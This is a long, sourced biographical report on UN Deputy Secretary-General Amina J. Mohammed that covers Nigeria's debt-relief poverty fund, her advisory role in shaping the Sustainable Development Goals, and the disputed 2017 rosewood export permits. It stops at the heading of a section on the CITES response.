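# Amina J. Mohammed: Her Career from Nigerian Development Policy to UN Deputy Secretary-General

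## How did she come to run Nigeria's anti-poverty spending, and did it work?

Amina J. Mohammed is a Nigerian-British official who has been Deputy Secretary-General of the United Nations, the second-ranking post in its Secretariat, since 2017. She worked for the architectural firm Archcon from 1981 to 1991, headed her own company, Afri-Projects Consortium, from 1991 to 2001, and coordinated a UN task force on gender and education from 2002 to 2005. From 2005 to 2011 she ran the Nigerian president's office for the Millennium Development Goals. She advised UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon on their successor goals from 2012 to 2015, and was Nigeria's environment minister from November 2015 to February 2017. Xinhua's *UN deputy chief denies intention of running for next secretary-general* (2026) reports that in July 2026 she told journalists she was not a candidate to succeed António Guterres,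 whose term ends at the end of that year.

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) were eight goals on poverty, schooling, health and related matters that grew out of a UN summit in 2000 and had a deadline of 2015. They had numerical targets, such as cutting deaths among children under five by two-thirds from the 1990 level. In September 2015, UN member states adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) to replace them, with a deadline of 2030. The Paris Club, which matters most for the first part of her career, is an informal group of creditor governments that negotiates jointly with debtor countries.

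### From building projects to debt relief

Mohammed came to development policy from the construction business. She spent a decade at Archcon, which designed buildings in association with the British practice Norman and Dawbarn, before founding Afri-Projects Consortium. Her first large policy role was at the UN Millennium Project, an advisory body that worked out how countries could meet the Millennium Development Goals. In Nigeria, she belonged to President Olusegun Obasanjo's economic team, which wrote the country's 2004 reform programme, the National Economic Empowerment and Development Strategy. She went by Amina Az-Zubair in those years.

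That team's main aim was to get rid of the foreign debt. Nigeria had borrowed heavily from the late 1970s and fallen behind on its payments when oil prices dropped in the 1980s. By the end of 2004 it owed the Paris Club about $30 billion. It was paying about $1 billion a year, roughly a third of what fell due, so the debt kept growing. The fullest account of what happened next is *Mutual interests*, a 2011 Belgian-Dutch evaluation led by IOB, the Dutch foreign ministry's evaluation department. It does not include Mohammed among the main Nigerian negotiators, whom it identifies as finance minister Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Mansur Muhtar of the Debt Management Office and central bank governor Charles Soludo.

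The October 2005 agreement covered $30.4 billion of debt and worked in two stages. Nigeria first paid $6.3 billion, mostly arrears, and the creditors cancelled $8 billion of what remained. The second cancellation depended on the International Monetary Fund approving a first review of Nigeria's reforms. Nigeria paid a further $6.1 billion, partly to buy back the last of the debt at a discount worth $2 billion, and the creditors then cancelled another $8 billion. In all, Nigeria paid $12.4 billion and the creditors gave up $18 billion.

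The deal freed $1 billion a year in Nigeria's budget for fighting poverty, because the country no longer had to make its yearly debt payments. But Nigeria had just handed over twelve years' worth of those payments at once, and IOB calculated that the deal would not leave it ahead in cash terms until 2019. Nigeria could afford this because it had saved oil revenue in a special account while prices were high. The "debt-relief gains" were therefore more a promise about how to spend part of the budget than a windfall. The creditors had insisted on that promise, requiring Nigeria to track its spending on the MDGs and set up a fund for the savings.

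Obasanjo created the Office of the Senior Special Assistant to the President on the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) and put Mohammed in charge. She stayed on under his successors, Umaru Yar'Adua and Goodluck Jonathan. In *Debt Relief and MDGs in Nigeria*, published in January 2013 by the European policy institute ECDPM, Christopher Otabor, an official of the office, described its head as ranking with a junior minister and reporting directly to the president. The office had to make sure that ministries spent the gains from debt relief on the MDGs, check what they had bought, and find out whether the spending had helped. It did not build clinics or hire teachers itself.

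### How the Virtual Poverty Fund worked

The fund was "virtual" because its money stayed in the ordinary federal budget, set apart by a label on each budget line and rules attached to that label. The federal government had made about three-quarters of the old debt payments, so it put about $750 million a year, or roughly 100 billion naira, into the fund. The states had made the rest, and their share of the savings did not go into the fund.

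Each year's cycle began with proposals from ministries in ten sectors, including health, education, water, agriculture, power and roads. A ministry had to show that a project added to what it already planned, fitted its medium-term strategy and would produce results quickly. It also had to supply a work plan and evidence that the project would last. It could not use the money for salaries, overheads or old debts. A committee under the president, with members from government, business and civil society, guided the choice of projects, and the cabinet approved the final spending.

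The Accountant-General's office then changed the government's chart of accounts, the list of codes under which it records every expense, to give lines paid for from debt relief their own code. A teacher training programme, for example, was still in the education ministry's budget, but anyone reading the accounts could now see that debt relief paid for it. Ministries spent from these lines during the year, put contracts through a central procurement check, and returned any unspent money at the end of the year.

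In *The 2006 Budget Speech*, Obasanjo committed the whole federal gain from debt relief in the first year, N100 billion, to spending that would reduce poverty. The main volume of IOB's *Mutual interests* lists the budget lines in detail.

| Sector, 2006 | Allocation (N billion) | Largest lines (N billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 21.29 | Primary care 9.05; immunisation 5.50; HIV/AIDS 4.75 |
| Water supply | 19.22 | Rural supply 9.80; national supply 9.43 |
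| Education | 18.22 | Basic education 6.75; National Teachers' Institute 4.00 |
| Power | 16.96 | Rural electrification 16.96 |
| Federal highways | 9.86 | |
| Agriculture | 9.40 | Rural infrastructure 5.00 |
| Women and youth | 1.99 | Youth entrepreneurship 0.86 |
| Environment and housing | 1.98 | Erosion control 0.65 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 1.00 | |
| Total | 99.92 | |

(IOB prints N19.22 billion for education, but its individual lines add up to N18.22 billion, and only the lower figure brings the total to N100 billion.)

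Of that N100 billion, ministries spent N71.8 billion and returned N28.2 billion. IOB took the refunds as a sign of accountability, which is fair, because untracked money is rarely returned. But the refunds also mean that more than a quarter of the planned work did not happen that year. In 2007, when the budget passed late, ministries spent only 56 per cent of their allocation. In 2008 and 2009 they spent a little over three-quarters.

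Monitoring was the most unusual part. Mohammed's office sent outsiders to inspect the projects. Private consultants judged the technical work, while civil society groups checked whether communities had taken part and benefited. About 1,000 groups applied, and the office chose 51. The consultants and the groups filled in different forms so that each could expose gaps in the other's account. Every state and the capital had a team, and there were also six regional teams and one national team. From 2009, a website listed the roughly 20,000 projects.

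The inspectors often found poor results. They counted only 24 per cent of the 2006 education projects as complete. Some new clinics had no water or electricity. A tree-planting scheme in the dry north failed because nobody had budgeted for looking after the trees in later years. Many villagers first heard of their project when it arrived, and some would have preferred a clinic to the power line they got. The civil society groups judged the work on most projects unsatisfactory.

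But the inspections also seem to have helped get projects finished. Contractors went back to sites they had abandoned, and the completion rate in education rose to 48 per cent for 2007 and 73 per cent for 2008. The office cut off funding to sectors that performed badly and gave more to those that did well. It had less success with "quick wins", small projects that members of parliament helped to choose for their constituencies. These received 13 per cent of the money from 2006 to 2010, and inspectors found fewer than half of the 2008 batch finished. IOB thought these projects might be less urgent for the MDGs but gave parliament a reason to keep the fund going.

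### Grants to states and the midwives scheme

Nigeria's 36 states control their own budgets and, with local governments, run much of the primary health care and schooling that the MDGs targeted. The federal government could not order the states to spend more on either, so from 2007 Mohammed's office offered them money through the Conditional Grants Scheme.

A state that wanted a grant had to submit projects, show that it had staff to carry them out, pay its own contribution into a dedicated account, provide a bank guarantee and sign an agreement with the federal government. Contributions were voluntary in the first year and compulsory from 2008. IOB's text puts the required share at half the federal grant, but its tables show that the states paid almost exactly as much as they received, about N51 billion on each side in 2008 and 2009. ECDPM also describes an equal match. The office approved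 projects in 19 states in 2007 and in 34 by 2009. Most of the money went to primary health care, water and sanitation.

The scheme was a clever answer to a constitutional problem, and it clearly drew the states in, but it is less certain that they built better than the federal ministries. IOB concluded that the states completed more of their projects on average, but its counts for 2008 support this only if the constituency projects are counted as federal. Without them, federal bodies had finished about 70 per cent of the projects that inspectors visited, and the states 59 per cent. The backlog grew so long that the office suspended new grants to states in the 2010 budget until they had finished the old projects, and opened the scheme to 113 local governments instead. IOB doubted that these would do better, because they had even less capacity.

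Some of the grant money paid for cash transfers to very poor households. A family received $10 to $33 a month for up to a year if it kept its children in school and used the public clinics. It then received a lump sum of up to $560 to start a small business. By 2009 the programme had reached 22,000 households in a country of 150 million people, too few to affect any national statistic.

The Midwives Service Scheme, which began in 2009, aimed to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, one of Nigeria's worst problems. It used debt-relief money to recruit and train midwives and post them to primary health centres, mainly in rural areas where women often gave birth without skilled help. IOB counted 2,500 midwives in post but could not yet see any effect. The share of births with a skilled attendant had moved between 35 and 44 per cent over the decade without a clear trend, and IOB's figures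 ended too early to test the scheme. Otabor wrote in 2013 that the scheme had made "a dent" in maternal mortality, but gave no number.

### What the evaluators could and could not show

The joint evaluation remains the most thorough outside study of the fund. Belgium and the Netherlands, both creditors in the deal, commissioned it. Neither had wanted the deal at first, because they thought Nigeria could afford its debt. They hired two consultancies, Ecorys and Oxford Policy Management. The economist Geske Dijkstra led the team, which studied documents, interviewed officials in Brussels, The Hague and Washington, and spent three weeks in Nigeria in August 2010, including visits to Kano and Cross River states. IOB presented the two states as illustrations and did not claim that they were representative of the rest.

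The team examined three ways debt relief might have helped: a smaller debt, lower yearly payments, and the reforms that the creditors demanded. It compared what happened with what was likely without relief. Nigeria would probably have kept paying $1 billion a year, and its foreign debt would have risen to $54 billion by 2009 instead of the actual $4 billion. The team relied on economic theory for the last step, from better policies to growth. If one of the three had produced the right kind of results, the team assumed that growth had benefited. This is a reasonable way to judge a single country with no close match for comparison, but it doesn't show how much of the growth came from the deal, let alone how much came from the fund.

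It is unclear how much the fund increased total spending, because ministries could use debt-relief money for projects they had already planned and spend their own money on something else, and no figures existed to show whether they had. Officials in Mohammed's office told the evaluators that all of the money added to spending in small ministries, but that larger ones such as health and education had probably done some of this switching. Those two had the largest shares of the federal allocation, 27 and 22 per cent.

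The budget totals offer little evidence that the fund increased spending on the MDGs. Federal MDG spending grew after 2005, but so did the rest of the budget, and the MDG share stayed between 19 and 23 per cent until 2009. Within education, the share fell after 2006. The fund itself shrank from 14 per cent of actual federal capital spending in 2006 to 8 per cent in 2008. However, it made up 57 per cent of capital spending on health in its first year, and an official in one social ministry believed that without it the money would have gone to power and steel. IOB concluded that most of the spending was additional, which may be right, but that conclusion rests largely on the word of people who were involved.

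The economy grew by 6 or 7 per cent a year from 2004 to 2009, and the evaluators thought that debt relief had made a modest contribution. They gave most of the credit to reforms that Nigeria had undertaken before the fund existed, in the hope of winning the deal. They could say little about poverty because the latest income data dated from 2004, two years before the fund began spending.

The remaining indicators, for health, schooling and services, were mixed. Between 2006 and 2008, one national survey found that the share of people using health facilities rose from 55 to 80 per cent, child immunisation from 24 to 42 per cent, and access to drinking water from 51 to 54 per cent. In the same survey, care during pregnancy fell from 72 to 43 per cent, access to modern toilets from 58 to 40, and access to electricity from 55 to 46, although rural electrification had been the largest item in the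 fund's first budget. Such large changes within two years are also a reason for some doubt about the survey, whose 2008 figures were preliminary.

Between 2003 and 2008, under-five mortality fell from 201 to 157 per 1,000 births and maternal mortality from 800 to 545 per 100,000, but the fund started only three years into that period. IOB allowed that more immunisation might have contributed to the fall in child deaths. It thought the fund could hardly explain the drop in maternal deaths, since there had been no matching rise in births with skilled help. It also ruled out the fund's bed nets and HIV projects as a cause of the declines in malaria and HIV, which had begun earlier. Primary enrolment rose from 81 per cent to about 90 over these years, but IOB thought the likelier cause was a separate federal programme that was already paying the states for basic education.

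### What the office claimed, and what came after her

Claims about the fund's outputs are easier to support than claims about its outcomes. By 2010 the fund had helped to pay for the training of 300,000 teachers, more than 3,000 primary health centres, 36,000 water schemes and 126 million doses of vaccine, according to IOB. That is a lot for four years in which actual annual spending never reached $750 million, even if some of it would have happened anyway. Otabor went further in ECDPM, writing that the immunisation programme, which debt relief had largely funded, had saved several hundred thousand children, and that the teachers had raised enrolment. He gave no calculation for the first claim, and enrolment also rose for other reasons.

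Mohammed can most safely be credited with the system for running and monitoring the fund. IOB attributed the fund's survival and its new methods largely to the "remarkable efforts" of her small office, along with support from the presidency. Civil society groups that had opposed the debt deal changed their minds once they were inspecting its projects. The health ministry began to plan in terms of targets and costs because the fund required it. These practices did not spread as far as she had hoped. By 2010 neither the health nor the education ministry had extended the inspections to the rest of its spending. In that year's budget the government also dropped the separate code for debt-relief lines because it was changing its accounting system, temporarily losing the feature that had made the fund traceable. The office still had no formal standing as a government body, which left it vulnerable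 to the next president's wishes.

She left in 2011, four years before the MDGs fell due, so her successors share responsibility for the final results. The grants continued, and by 2013 they were helping to pay for health insurance for more than 600,000 women and children. But Nigeria was still far from its targets. Based on the World Bank's 1990 figure of 235 deaths per 1,000 births, it had to reduce under-five mortality to about 78, and the 2008 rate was twice that. Otabor acknowledged in 2013 that reports placed the country among those least likely to meet the goals. By the deadline, Nigeria had missed the target for child deaths, and millions of its children were still not in primary school.

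## What was her part in creating the Sustainable Development Goals?

By 2012 Mohammed was running a think tank she had founded, the Center for Development Policy Solutions, and teaching at Columbia University in New York. Ban Ki-moon appointed her his Special Adviser on Post-2015 Development Planning on 7 June that year, according to IISD (2012), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. "Post-2015" was the UN's shorthand for whatever would follow the MDGs, which Mohammed had spent six years applying in Nigeria and now had to help replace.

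### An idea older than her appointment

The SDGs did not start with Mohammed, or with the UN's own staff. Paula Caballero, an official in Colombia's foreign ministry, suggested them to her minister in January 2011. She wanted goals that would apply to rich countries as well as poor ones and give the environment far more room. Caballero and Londoño (2022), in *Redefining Development*, describe how they and a few allies sold the idea to other governments. In *Rio+20* (2011), Colombia and Guatemala put a joint proposal to their neighbours that August. Many developing countries resisted at first. They feared losing aid if more ambitious goals displaced the MDGs, according to von Haaren and Berger (2026), in *What Do the 2015 SDG Negotiations Teach Us for a Beyond-2030 Framework?*

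At Rio+20, the UN conference on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, the hardest question was who would write the goals. Rich countries wanted the Secretary-General to write them, since UN officials had drawn up the MDGs. Khan (2016), who negotiated on the subject for the Group of 77 (G77), the main coalition of developing countries, recalled in *The SDG Story* that the group would not accept this under any circumstances. On the last evening, he and Caballero drafted six paragraphs and handed them to the Brazilian hosts. The conference gave the task of writing the goals to an Open Working Group of governments, which would report to the General Assembly.

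That decision limited Mohammed's job as Ban's adviser two weeks after she got it, because neither of them would be writing the goals. She had faced the same limit once before. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Intention to Appoint Amina J. Mohammed of Nigeria Deputy Secretary-General* lists her as a member of Ban's Global Sustainability Panel, and Khan recalled that the organisers of Rio+20 had asked that panel to stay out of the negotiations.

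### What an adviser could do

Her office described the new arrangements in a 2012 paper, *UN Process for Coordinating the Post-2015 UN Development Agenda*, which acknowledged that the new framework was "the prerogative of the Member States". The adviser was to build consensus on Ban's behalf, represent him in the debate and coordinate the many groups preparing material.

Other people did the writing. Ban had appointed a High-level Panel of politicians and other public figures to advise him, and its independent secretariat answered to the panel's co-chairs. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) was to write Ban's own 2013 report to the General Assembly. DESA and the UN Development Programme jointly led the team that gave the Open Working Group technical help. According to a note on the office's chart, existing reporting lines would not change, so the post gave Mohammed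 no new authority over any of these groups.

Mohammed's post gave her a seat on the High-level Panel. She was also one of four senior officials in a coordination group, and two of the others came from the bodies that supported the Open Working Group. She could therefore pass information from the panel to the officials helping the governments, and back to Ban. She could chase deadlines and try to persuade delegates, but she had no authority to instruct negotiators.

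### Who wrote the documents

The High-level Panel finished first, submitting its report on 30 May 2013, a day ahead of the deadline. Its 27 members worked under three co-chairs: British prime minister David Cameron, Indonesian president Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono and Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. Mohammed can share the credit for the timing, since delivering the report on schedule was one of the few concrete duties in her job description. The panel proposed a somewhat longer list of goals than the MDGs, still mostly about poverty. Von Haaren and Berger found that some governments dismissed it as the work of donors.

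The Open Working Group began in March 2013 under two ambassadors, Macharia Kamau of Kenya and Csaba Kőrösi of Hungary. It had only 30 seats, so the 70 governments that wanted one shared them, mostly in threes. This broke up the usual blocs, because a country had to agree with its seat-mates before it could speak for them. The group spent a year hearing evidence before it negotiated the goals. In May 2014 delegates were discussing 16 "focus areas", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the UN General Assembly's (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014). On 19 July they agreed on 17 goals and 169 targets.

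UN officials influenced this text, mainly through briefs from the technical team. Mohammed's documented part is small. IISD (2014) reported that, ten days after the group finished, she wrote to the outside organisations that had taken part to pass on Ban's thanks and explain the next steps. Von Haaren and Berger, drawing on a book that Kamau co-wrote, report that Ban and the president of the General Assembly had doubted the group would succeed and kept the other preparations going in case it failed. In September 2014 the General Assembly made the group's proposal the main basis for the final talks.

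Governments had also asked Ban to pull all the contributions together, and in December 2014 he did so in a synthesis report published under his name, "The Road to Dignity by 2030". Mohammed presented it to the press on 8 January 2015. According to IISD (2015), she said its drafters had given priority to what governments had already produced, above all the Open Working Group's text, and that Ban's side would use the recommendations to push for ambition in the talks.

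Ban's report arranged the agenda under six "essential elements": dignity, people, prosperity, planet, justice and partnership. Four of these reappear in the preamble of the 2030 Agenda, whose headings are people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnership. The overlap suggests that the report influenced how governments presented the goals. It had much less effect on the goals themselves, which governments had already written.

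Kamau stayed on to run the final talks among all 193 member states, now with Ireland's ambassador, David Donoghue. In *Die Verhandlungen zur Agenda 2030 für nachhaltige Entwicklung*, Donoghue (2020) recalled that they produced each draft, listened to the objections and came back with a new compromise a few days later. They needed six drafts. Because the agreement required consensus, any government could in effect veto any word. The talks ended on 2 August 2015, and a summit in New York adopted the 2030 Agenda on 25 September.

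### "Instrumental", or in charge?

The UN has come to credit Mohammed with a larger role in creating the goals. When António Guterres chose her as his deputy, her official biography called her "instrumental in bringing about the 2030 Agenda". ITU's *Amina J. Mohammed* (2023), a biography published by the UN's telecommunications agency, says she "led the process" that produced the agreement, and UN DESA's *Speaker Bio* (2025) repeats that wording. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had already made the larger claim while she was still Nigeria's environment minister, when it introduced her as having overseen the development and adoption of the goals.

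People who took part in the talks or watched them closely give most of the credit to the diplomats. Donoghue acknowledged the support of UN officials but wrote that he and Kamau were responsible for getting past the obstacles. In *Final Open Working Group on Sustainable Development Goals reaches consensus* (2014), Dodds, a researcher with two decades in the field, credited Kamau and Kőrösi with steering the Open Working Group to agreement. Many speakers at the September summit praised the same three ambassadors, according to IISD's *Taking Stock*. Caballero and Londoño's book thanks about a dozen UN officials and has no index entry for Mohammed, but its account ends in June 2012, when she had barely started.

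These accounts have their own bias. Donoghue was describing his own work, and the Colombians were defending their claim to the idea. Most of Mohammed's job was also persuasion, which leaves less of a record than drafting. When she left in 2015, Ban thanked her in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, Congratulating Amina J. Mohammed of Nigeria on Ministerial Post* for helping to "bring people together, enlist new partners to the cause and reach global consensus". The tribute is weak evidence, but it describes the work her office had been set up to do.

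Saying that Mohammed "led the process" is therefore defensible only if "the process" means the Secretary-General's side of it, because governments led the part that produced the goals and had fought at Rio to do so. "Instrumental" is more accurate. The most accurate short description may come from Ighobor's December 2015 interview for the UN magazine *Africa Renewal*, which describes her as "heavily involved" in planning the goals and in getting governments, companies and civil society to agree on them.

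### The dispute over 17 goals

The Open Working Group was supposed to produce goals that were concise, easy to communicate and "limited in number", according to a United Nations briefing. It proposed 17 goals, more than twice as many as the MDGs, and eight times as many targets. Cameron, whose own panel had offered a shorter list, thought 17 were too many to communicate and might "end up sitting on a bookshelf", as quoted in News Sniffer's copy of the *Guardian* article *Sustainable development goals will be hard sell for United Nations*.

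The economist Abhijit Banerjee raised a more practical objection, telling Walker (2015), in *Longlist of goals*, that governments lacked the administrative capacity to track so many goals and would eventually treat them as a distraction from governing. An Indian economist on a government policy panel made a similar complaint in the World Economic Forum's *Do we need fewer development goals?* (2015), predicting that the list would drive governments "nuts".

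Shortening the list was difficult because it meant deciding what to cut, and the most contested goals would have been at risk first. Oxfam America's *Getting to less* took the complaint about length seriously, but it also called for the final list to tackle extreme inequality and climate change as well as poverty. Inequality and climate change had both been hard to include. Donor countries had opposed a separate goal on inequality, which survived only after pressure from developing countries, especially in Latin America, and from civil society groups. Some governments thought climate change belonged in the separate talks that led to the Paris Agreement.

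Mohammed answered publicly that the goals depended on one another and had to stay together. In Climate Diplomacy's *Out of the Ashes comes the Phoenix*, she described the first 15 as depending on the last two, which cover the rule of law and partnership. In InDepthNews' *I See a World Without Poverty, Says Amina Mohammed*, she argued for a common set of global indicators for comparing countries, with many more that each country would develop to suit its own priorities. Her answer is a reasonable reply to people who thought the list incoherent, but it does not really answer Banerjee, because national indicators add to the work he was worried about.

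Some northern governments wanted fewer goals, or at least sharper wording, but the G77 had the bargaining power to prevent most changes. It feared that reopening any part of the text, even for technical reasons, would undo the whole agreement, and Donoghue wrote that it largely got its way. He and Kamau asked UN statisticians and agencies to review the targets. The reviewers found a number of possible improvements, but the G77 accepted few of them. Negotiators revised three targets in the closing days, which Third World Economics, a magazine sympathetic to the G77, condemned as a breach of the coalition's red line.

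The Open Working Group had left an "x" in some targets where it could not agree on a number, and the G77 opposed filling in the blanks. Governments compromised on phrases such as "substantially increase", which make progress much harder to measure.

### The data revolution and the results so far

Many countries lacked the statistics needed even for targets with clear numbers. In 2014 Ban appointed an expert group on what he called a "data revolution" for sustainable development. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation, reported that the group had 24 members and would advise him on how to close gaps in data and strengthen national statistical offices. According to the announcement reproduced by Dodds (2014), Mohammed and Thomas Gass of DESA joined because of their posts, to link the group to the rest of the UN.

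The group's advice was meant to inform the synthesis report. When Mohammed presented that report, she argued that better data would help people hold governments to account. Her inspection teams in Nigeria had worked on the same principle.

The UN's 2026 progress report, published on 7 July, has trend data for 139 of the 169 SDG targets, but not for the other 30. Of the 139, 36 per cent (about 50 targets) are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent (about 68) are making only marginal progress, and 15 per cent (about 21) have fallen below their 2015 level, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's SDG Progress Report Urges Building on Proven Successes* (2026) and the United Nations (2026).

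The 36 per cent includes targets making "moderate progress", which the headline of News On AIR's *Only 36% of global SDG targets on track, says UN report* (2026) leaves out. The 2024 figure of 17 per cent, in UN News' *Sustainable development* (2024), counted only targets that were on track, so the two numbers do not show that progress has doubled. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network that Ban launched in 2012, expects the world to meet only 16 per cent of the targets by 2030, according to Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

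Still, safely managed drinking water has reached nearly a billion more people since 2015, and sanitation of the same standard has reached 1.2 billion more. In 2024 there were 30 per cent fewer new HIV infections than in 2015. As with Nigeria's debt-relief fund, it is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the goals.

The poor overall result is consistent with Banerjee's argument, but a pandemic and years of conflict, rising debt and falling aid could also be expected to produce it. There is no way to know whether ten goals would have worked better. Weak enforcement may matter more than the length of the list. The 2030 Agenda is not legally binding, and Donoghue and Kamau softened its wording to make national progress reports voluntary because developing countries feared they would lack the resources to meet stricter demands. The agenda depends on governments continuing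 to support it. In 2020 Donoghue wrote that no country had distanced itself from the agreement, but by 2026 the United States was actively opposing it.

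## What did she do as environment minister, and what is known about the rosewood permits?

President Muhammadu Buhari made Mohammed Nigeria's environment minister in November 2015, less than two months after governments adopted the SDGs. Her ministry set national forest policy and issued the permits for trade in endangered species. It had less control over the forests, because Nigeria's states decide who may cut timber. She also had no authority over the customs service, which checks what leaves the ports.

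### Fifteen months at the ministry

One of her main tasks was the clean-up of Ogoniland, a part of the Niger Delta polluted by decades of oil spills. In a November 2017 interview with TheCable, *How I tackled illegal wood export and deforestation, by Amina Mohammed*, she recalled that Buhari had asked her to stay on as minister partly to finish her work on the clean-up. The interviewer said people had expected it to start while she was in office. More than eight months after she left, the progress she cited was a set of clean-up demonstrations completed under her successor, Ibrahim Usman Jibril.

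Her other large task was tackling deforestation. She said forests covered less than 5 per cent of Nigeria. The most sudden threat was to kosso, a slow-growing tree of the West African dry forests that Chinese factories turn into rosewood furniture. The export boom had begun before she took office. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a Washington-based campaign group, estimated in *The Rosewood Racket* (2017) that Nigeria shipped an average of 5,600 kosso logs a day to China between January 2014 and June 2017. It considered almost all of this trade illegal, since Nigeria bans the export of raw logs and Taraba, the main producing state, had prohibited felling the tree.

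Mohammed suspended kosso exports twice. The first suspension ran from 30 April to 16 June 2016, according to *Application of Article XIII in Nigeria* (2018), a report by the secretariat of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). She lifted it because companies had already signed contracts abroad. In July, a national council she chaired agreed to suspend exports again, but only from 31 December, which left exporters about five months to keep shipping. The second suspension was meant to last three months but continued until mid-2017.

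She also worked on conservation rules. Nigeria co-sponsored a proposal for tighter international controls on kosso, and the controls took effect on 2 January 2017. Buhari signed a revised Endangered Species Act on 30 December 2016. On 3 February 2017, Mohammed inaugurated a committee of several ministries to recommend a longer-term forest policy.

These changes did not solve the problem. By 2018 loggers had depleted the kosso in most of the states where it grew. A 2021 review found serious weaknesses in Nigeria's wildlife laws, according to CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Nigeria* (2022), and the country began rewriting the act again. The new bill was still awaiting its third reading in the House of Representatives when Nigeria reported to CITES, according to *Application of Article XIII in Nigeria* (2025).

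### When she left

*Ms. Amina Mohammed*, a biography on a UN website, gives December 2016 as the end of her time as minister, while Mohammed and the ministry both give 24 February 2017. The later date is better supported, because even EIA, her main accuser, describes her inaugurating the forest committee as minister on 3 February. The UN had announced her new post by early January, so for several weeks she was both a serving minister and the incoming Deputy Secretary-General.

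The dates matter because she signed the disputed permits on 16 January 2017. She had the authority to sign them if she left office in February, but not if she left in December. If she left in February, the question is whether the permits themselves were proper. The later date also corrects EIA's account, which places the signing "a few days" before her departure, when it was 39 days before.

### How a CITES export permit works

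CITES controls trade through three lists, called appendices. Before a country exports a species on Appendix II, its authorities must find that the trade will not threaten the species' survival (a "non-detriment finding") and that the exporter obtained the goods legally. They then issue an export permit, which the exporter must present when the goods leave the country. Appendix III is less strict. A country lists a species there to get help protecting it, and exporters in other countries need only a certificate of origin.

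Senegal put kosso on Appendix III from 9 May 2016, so wood leaving Nigeria from that date needed a certificate of origin. Kosso moved to Appendix II on 2 January 2017, and exports then needed a full export permit. Mohammed told TheCable that Nigeria began issuing certificates for commercial exports on 16 August 2016. Any kosso shipped between the end of the first suspension and that date apparently had no valid Nigerian certificate.

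The ministry described its permit procedure in a statement quoted by Akosile and Akinwale (2017) in *Rosewood Exports*. An exporter applied, experts inspected the factory, and the ministry issued a letter of support. The exporter then invited officials to watch the containers being loaded and applied for the permit, which only the minister could sign.

The CITES secretariat advises countries not to issue permits after goods have left, because late permits make illegal trade easier to disguise. It allows a few exceptions, but the permit must state that it is retrospective and the secretariat must receive a copy. Mohammed's ministry knew the principle, as the head of its CITES division had warned exporters in July 2016 that they would get no certificate for wood they had already shipped.

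### What EIA alleged

EIA published its findings on 9 November 2017, after a two-year undercover investigation. It alleged that Chinese customs had stopped more than 10,000 containers of Nigerian kosso in 2016 because their papers were missing or false. At 140 logs to a container, that came to at least 1.4 million logs, worth about $300 million. It also alleged that Nigeria issued about 4,000 permits retrospectively in January 2017, and that Chinese importers used them to get the wood released. It wrote that Mohammed "appears" to have signed the permits, and that traders had bribed senior officials to get them.

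EIA had copies of only six permits, all dated 16 January 2017, with handwritten signatures resembling Mohammed's. It also printed a January 2017 permit that a shipping agent had matched to a consignment that left Nigeria in October 2016. This is the most direct evidence of retrospective use, but it covers one shipment and does not show what the ministry thought the permit was for. Chinese customs data showed the equivalent of 12,484 containers of Nigerian rosewood arriving in the first half of 2017, which is consistent with the release of a large backlog but does not show which permits released it.

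The 4,000 permits figure is an estimate. The highest serial number in the sample was 3,815, and EIA assumed that the numbering had started from zero that year and that most permits were for kosso. Traders gave EIA a similar number, as well as the count of stopped containers. China's CITES authority reportedly told one of EIA's sources that it had received more than 2,000 Nigerian kosso permits between January and March 2017, mostly for wood it was already holding. EIA had this account second-hand, but it would be important evidence if China confirmed it publicly.

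The bribery allegation rests on anonymous testimony. One agent said his association had paid 300 million naira, about $1 million, to members of the House of Representatives, and that "the Minister's money" was separate. Another man said Chinese businessmen had brought "some money to the Minister", which EIA took to mean the environment minister. None of the traders EIA quoted said he had personally given Mohammed money. They were talking to undercover investigators, so they may have spoken more frankly than they would in public, or exaggerated their connections.

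### How Mohammed, the UN and Nigeria replied

Mohammed confirmed to TheCable that she had signed 2,992 permits on 16 January 2017, while the second suspension was in force. She denied that any were illegal or backdated. She said the exporters had met all the requirements before 31 December and only her signature was late. By her account, the ministry had run out of forms, and the new watermarked ones, which were harder to forge, did not arrive until the first week of January. She was then away, first in the Niger Delta and later leading a presidential delegation to Algeria and Tunisia.

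She said that, to the best of her knowledge, the permits were for wood that had not yet left Nigeria. She also said that China had never told Nigeria it was holding containers, and that she had seen no evidence linking her signature to their release. She was "appalled" if traders had misused real or forged permits. She denied bribery: "I never demanded neither did I collect any bribe".

She did describe one permit granted after shipment. Two exporters had asked for papers for wood already abroad. The ministry refused one, who had never applied for a permit. The other had met the requirements but shipped the wood without waiting for the permit. The ministry granted it but fined the company, suspended the company for six months and informed the CITES secretariat.

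In an earlier interview with *Foreign Policy*, quoted in Human Rights Voices' *New allegations challenge the environment record of top UN official*, she said the certificates "came in bags, and I just signed them". Signing 2,992 forms in an eight-hour day would leave less than ten seconds for each. She must have relied on her officials' checks, as ministers often do, and that limits how far she could personally vouch for the shipments.

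UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed his "full support and confidence" in Mohammed, according to TheCable's *Amina Mohammed has my confidence and support, says UN sec-gen*. His spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said that she rejected any allegation of fraud and welcomed attention to a trade she had fought as minister. He repeated her explanation that she had signed the permits late because she insisted on proper checks and more secure forms.

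Nigeria's government was more combative. In the statement that Akosile and Akinwale quoted, Jibril called the allegations baseless and accused those making them of trying to smear both Mohammed and the government. He said that nobody in Nigeria or abroad was investigating her and that every permit had followed strict procedures. He also said that she had signed the permits in batches between August 2016 and January 2017, and that her reforms had "sanitised the wood industry". The ministry was defending its own work, since its officials had processed the permits, but it also held the records.

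### What CITES did next

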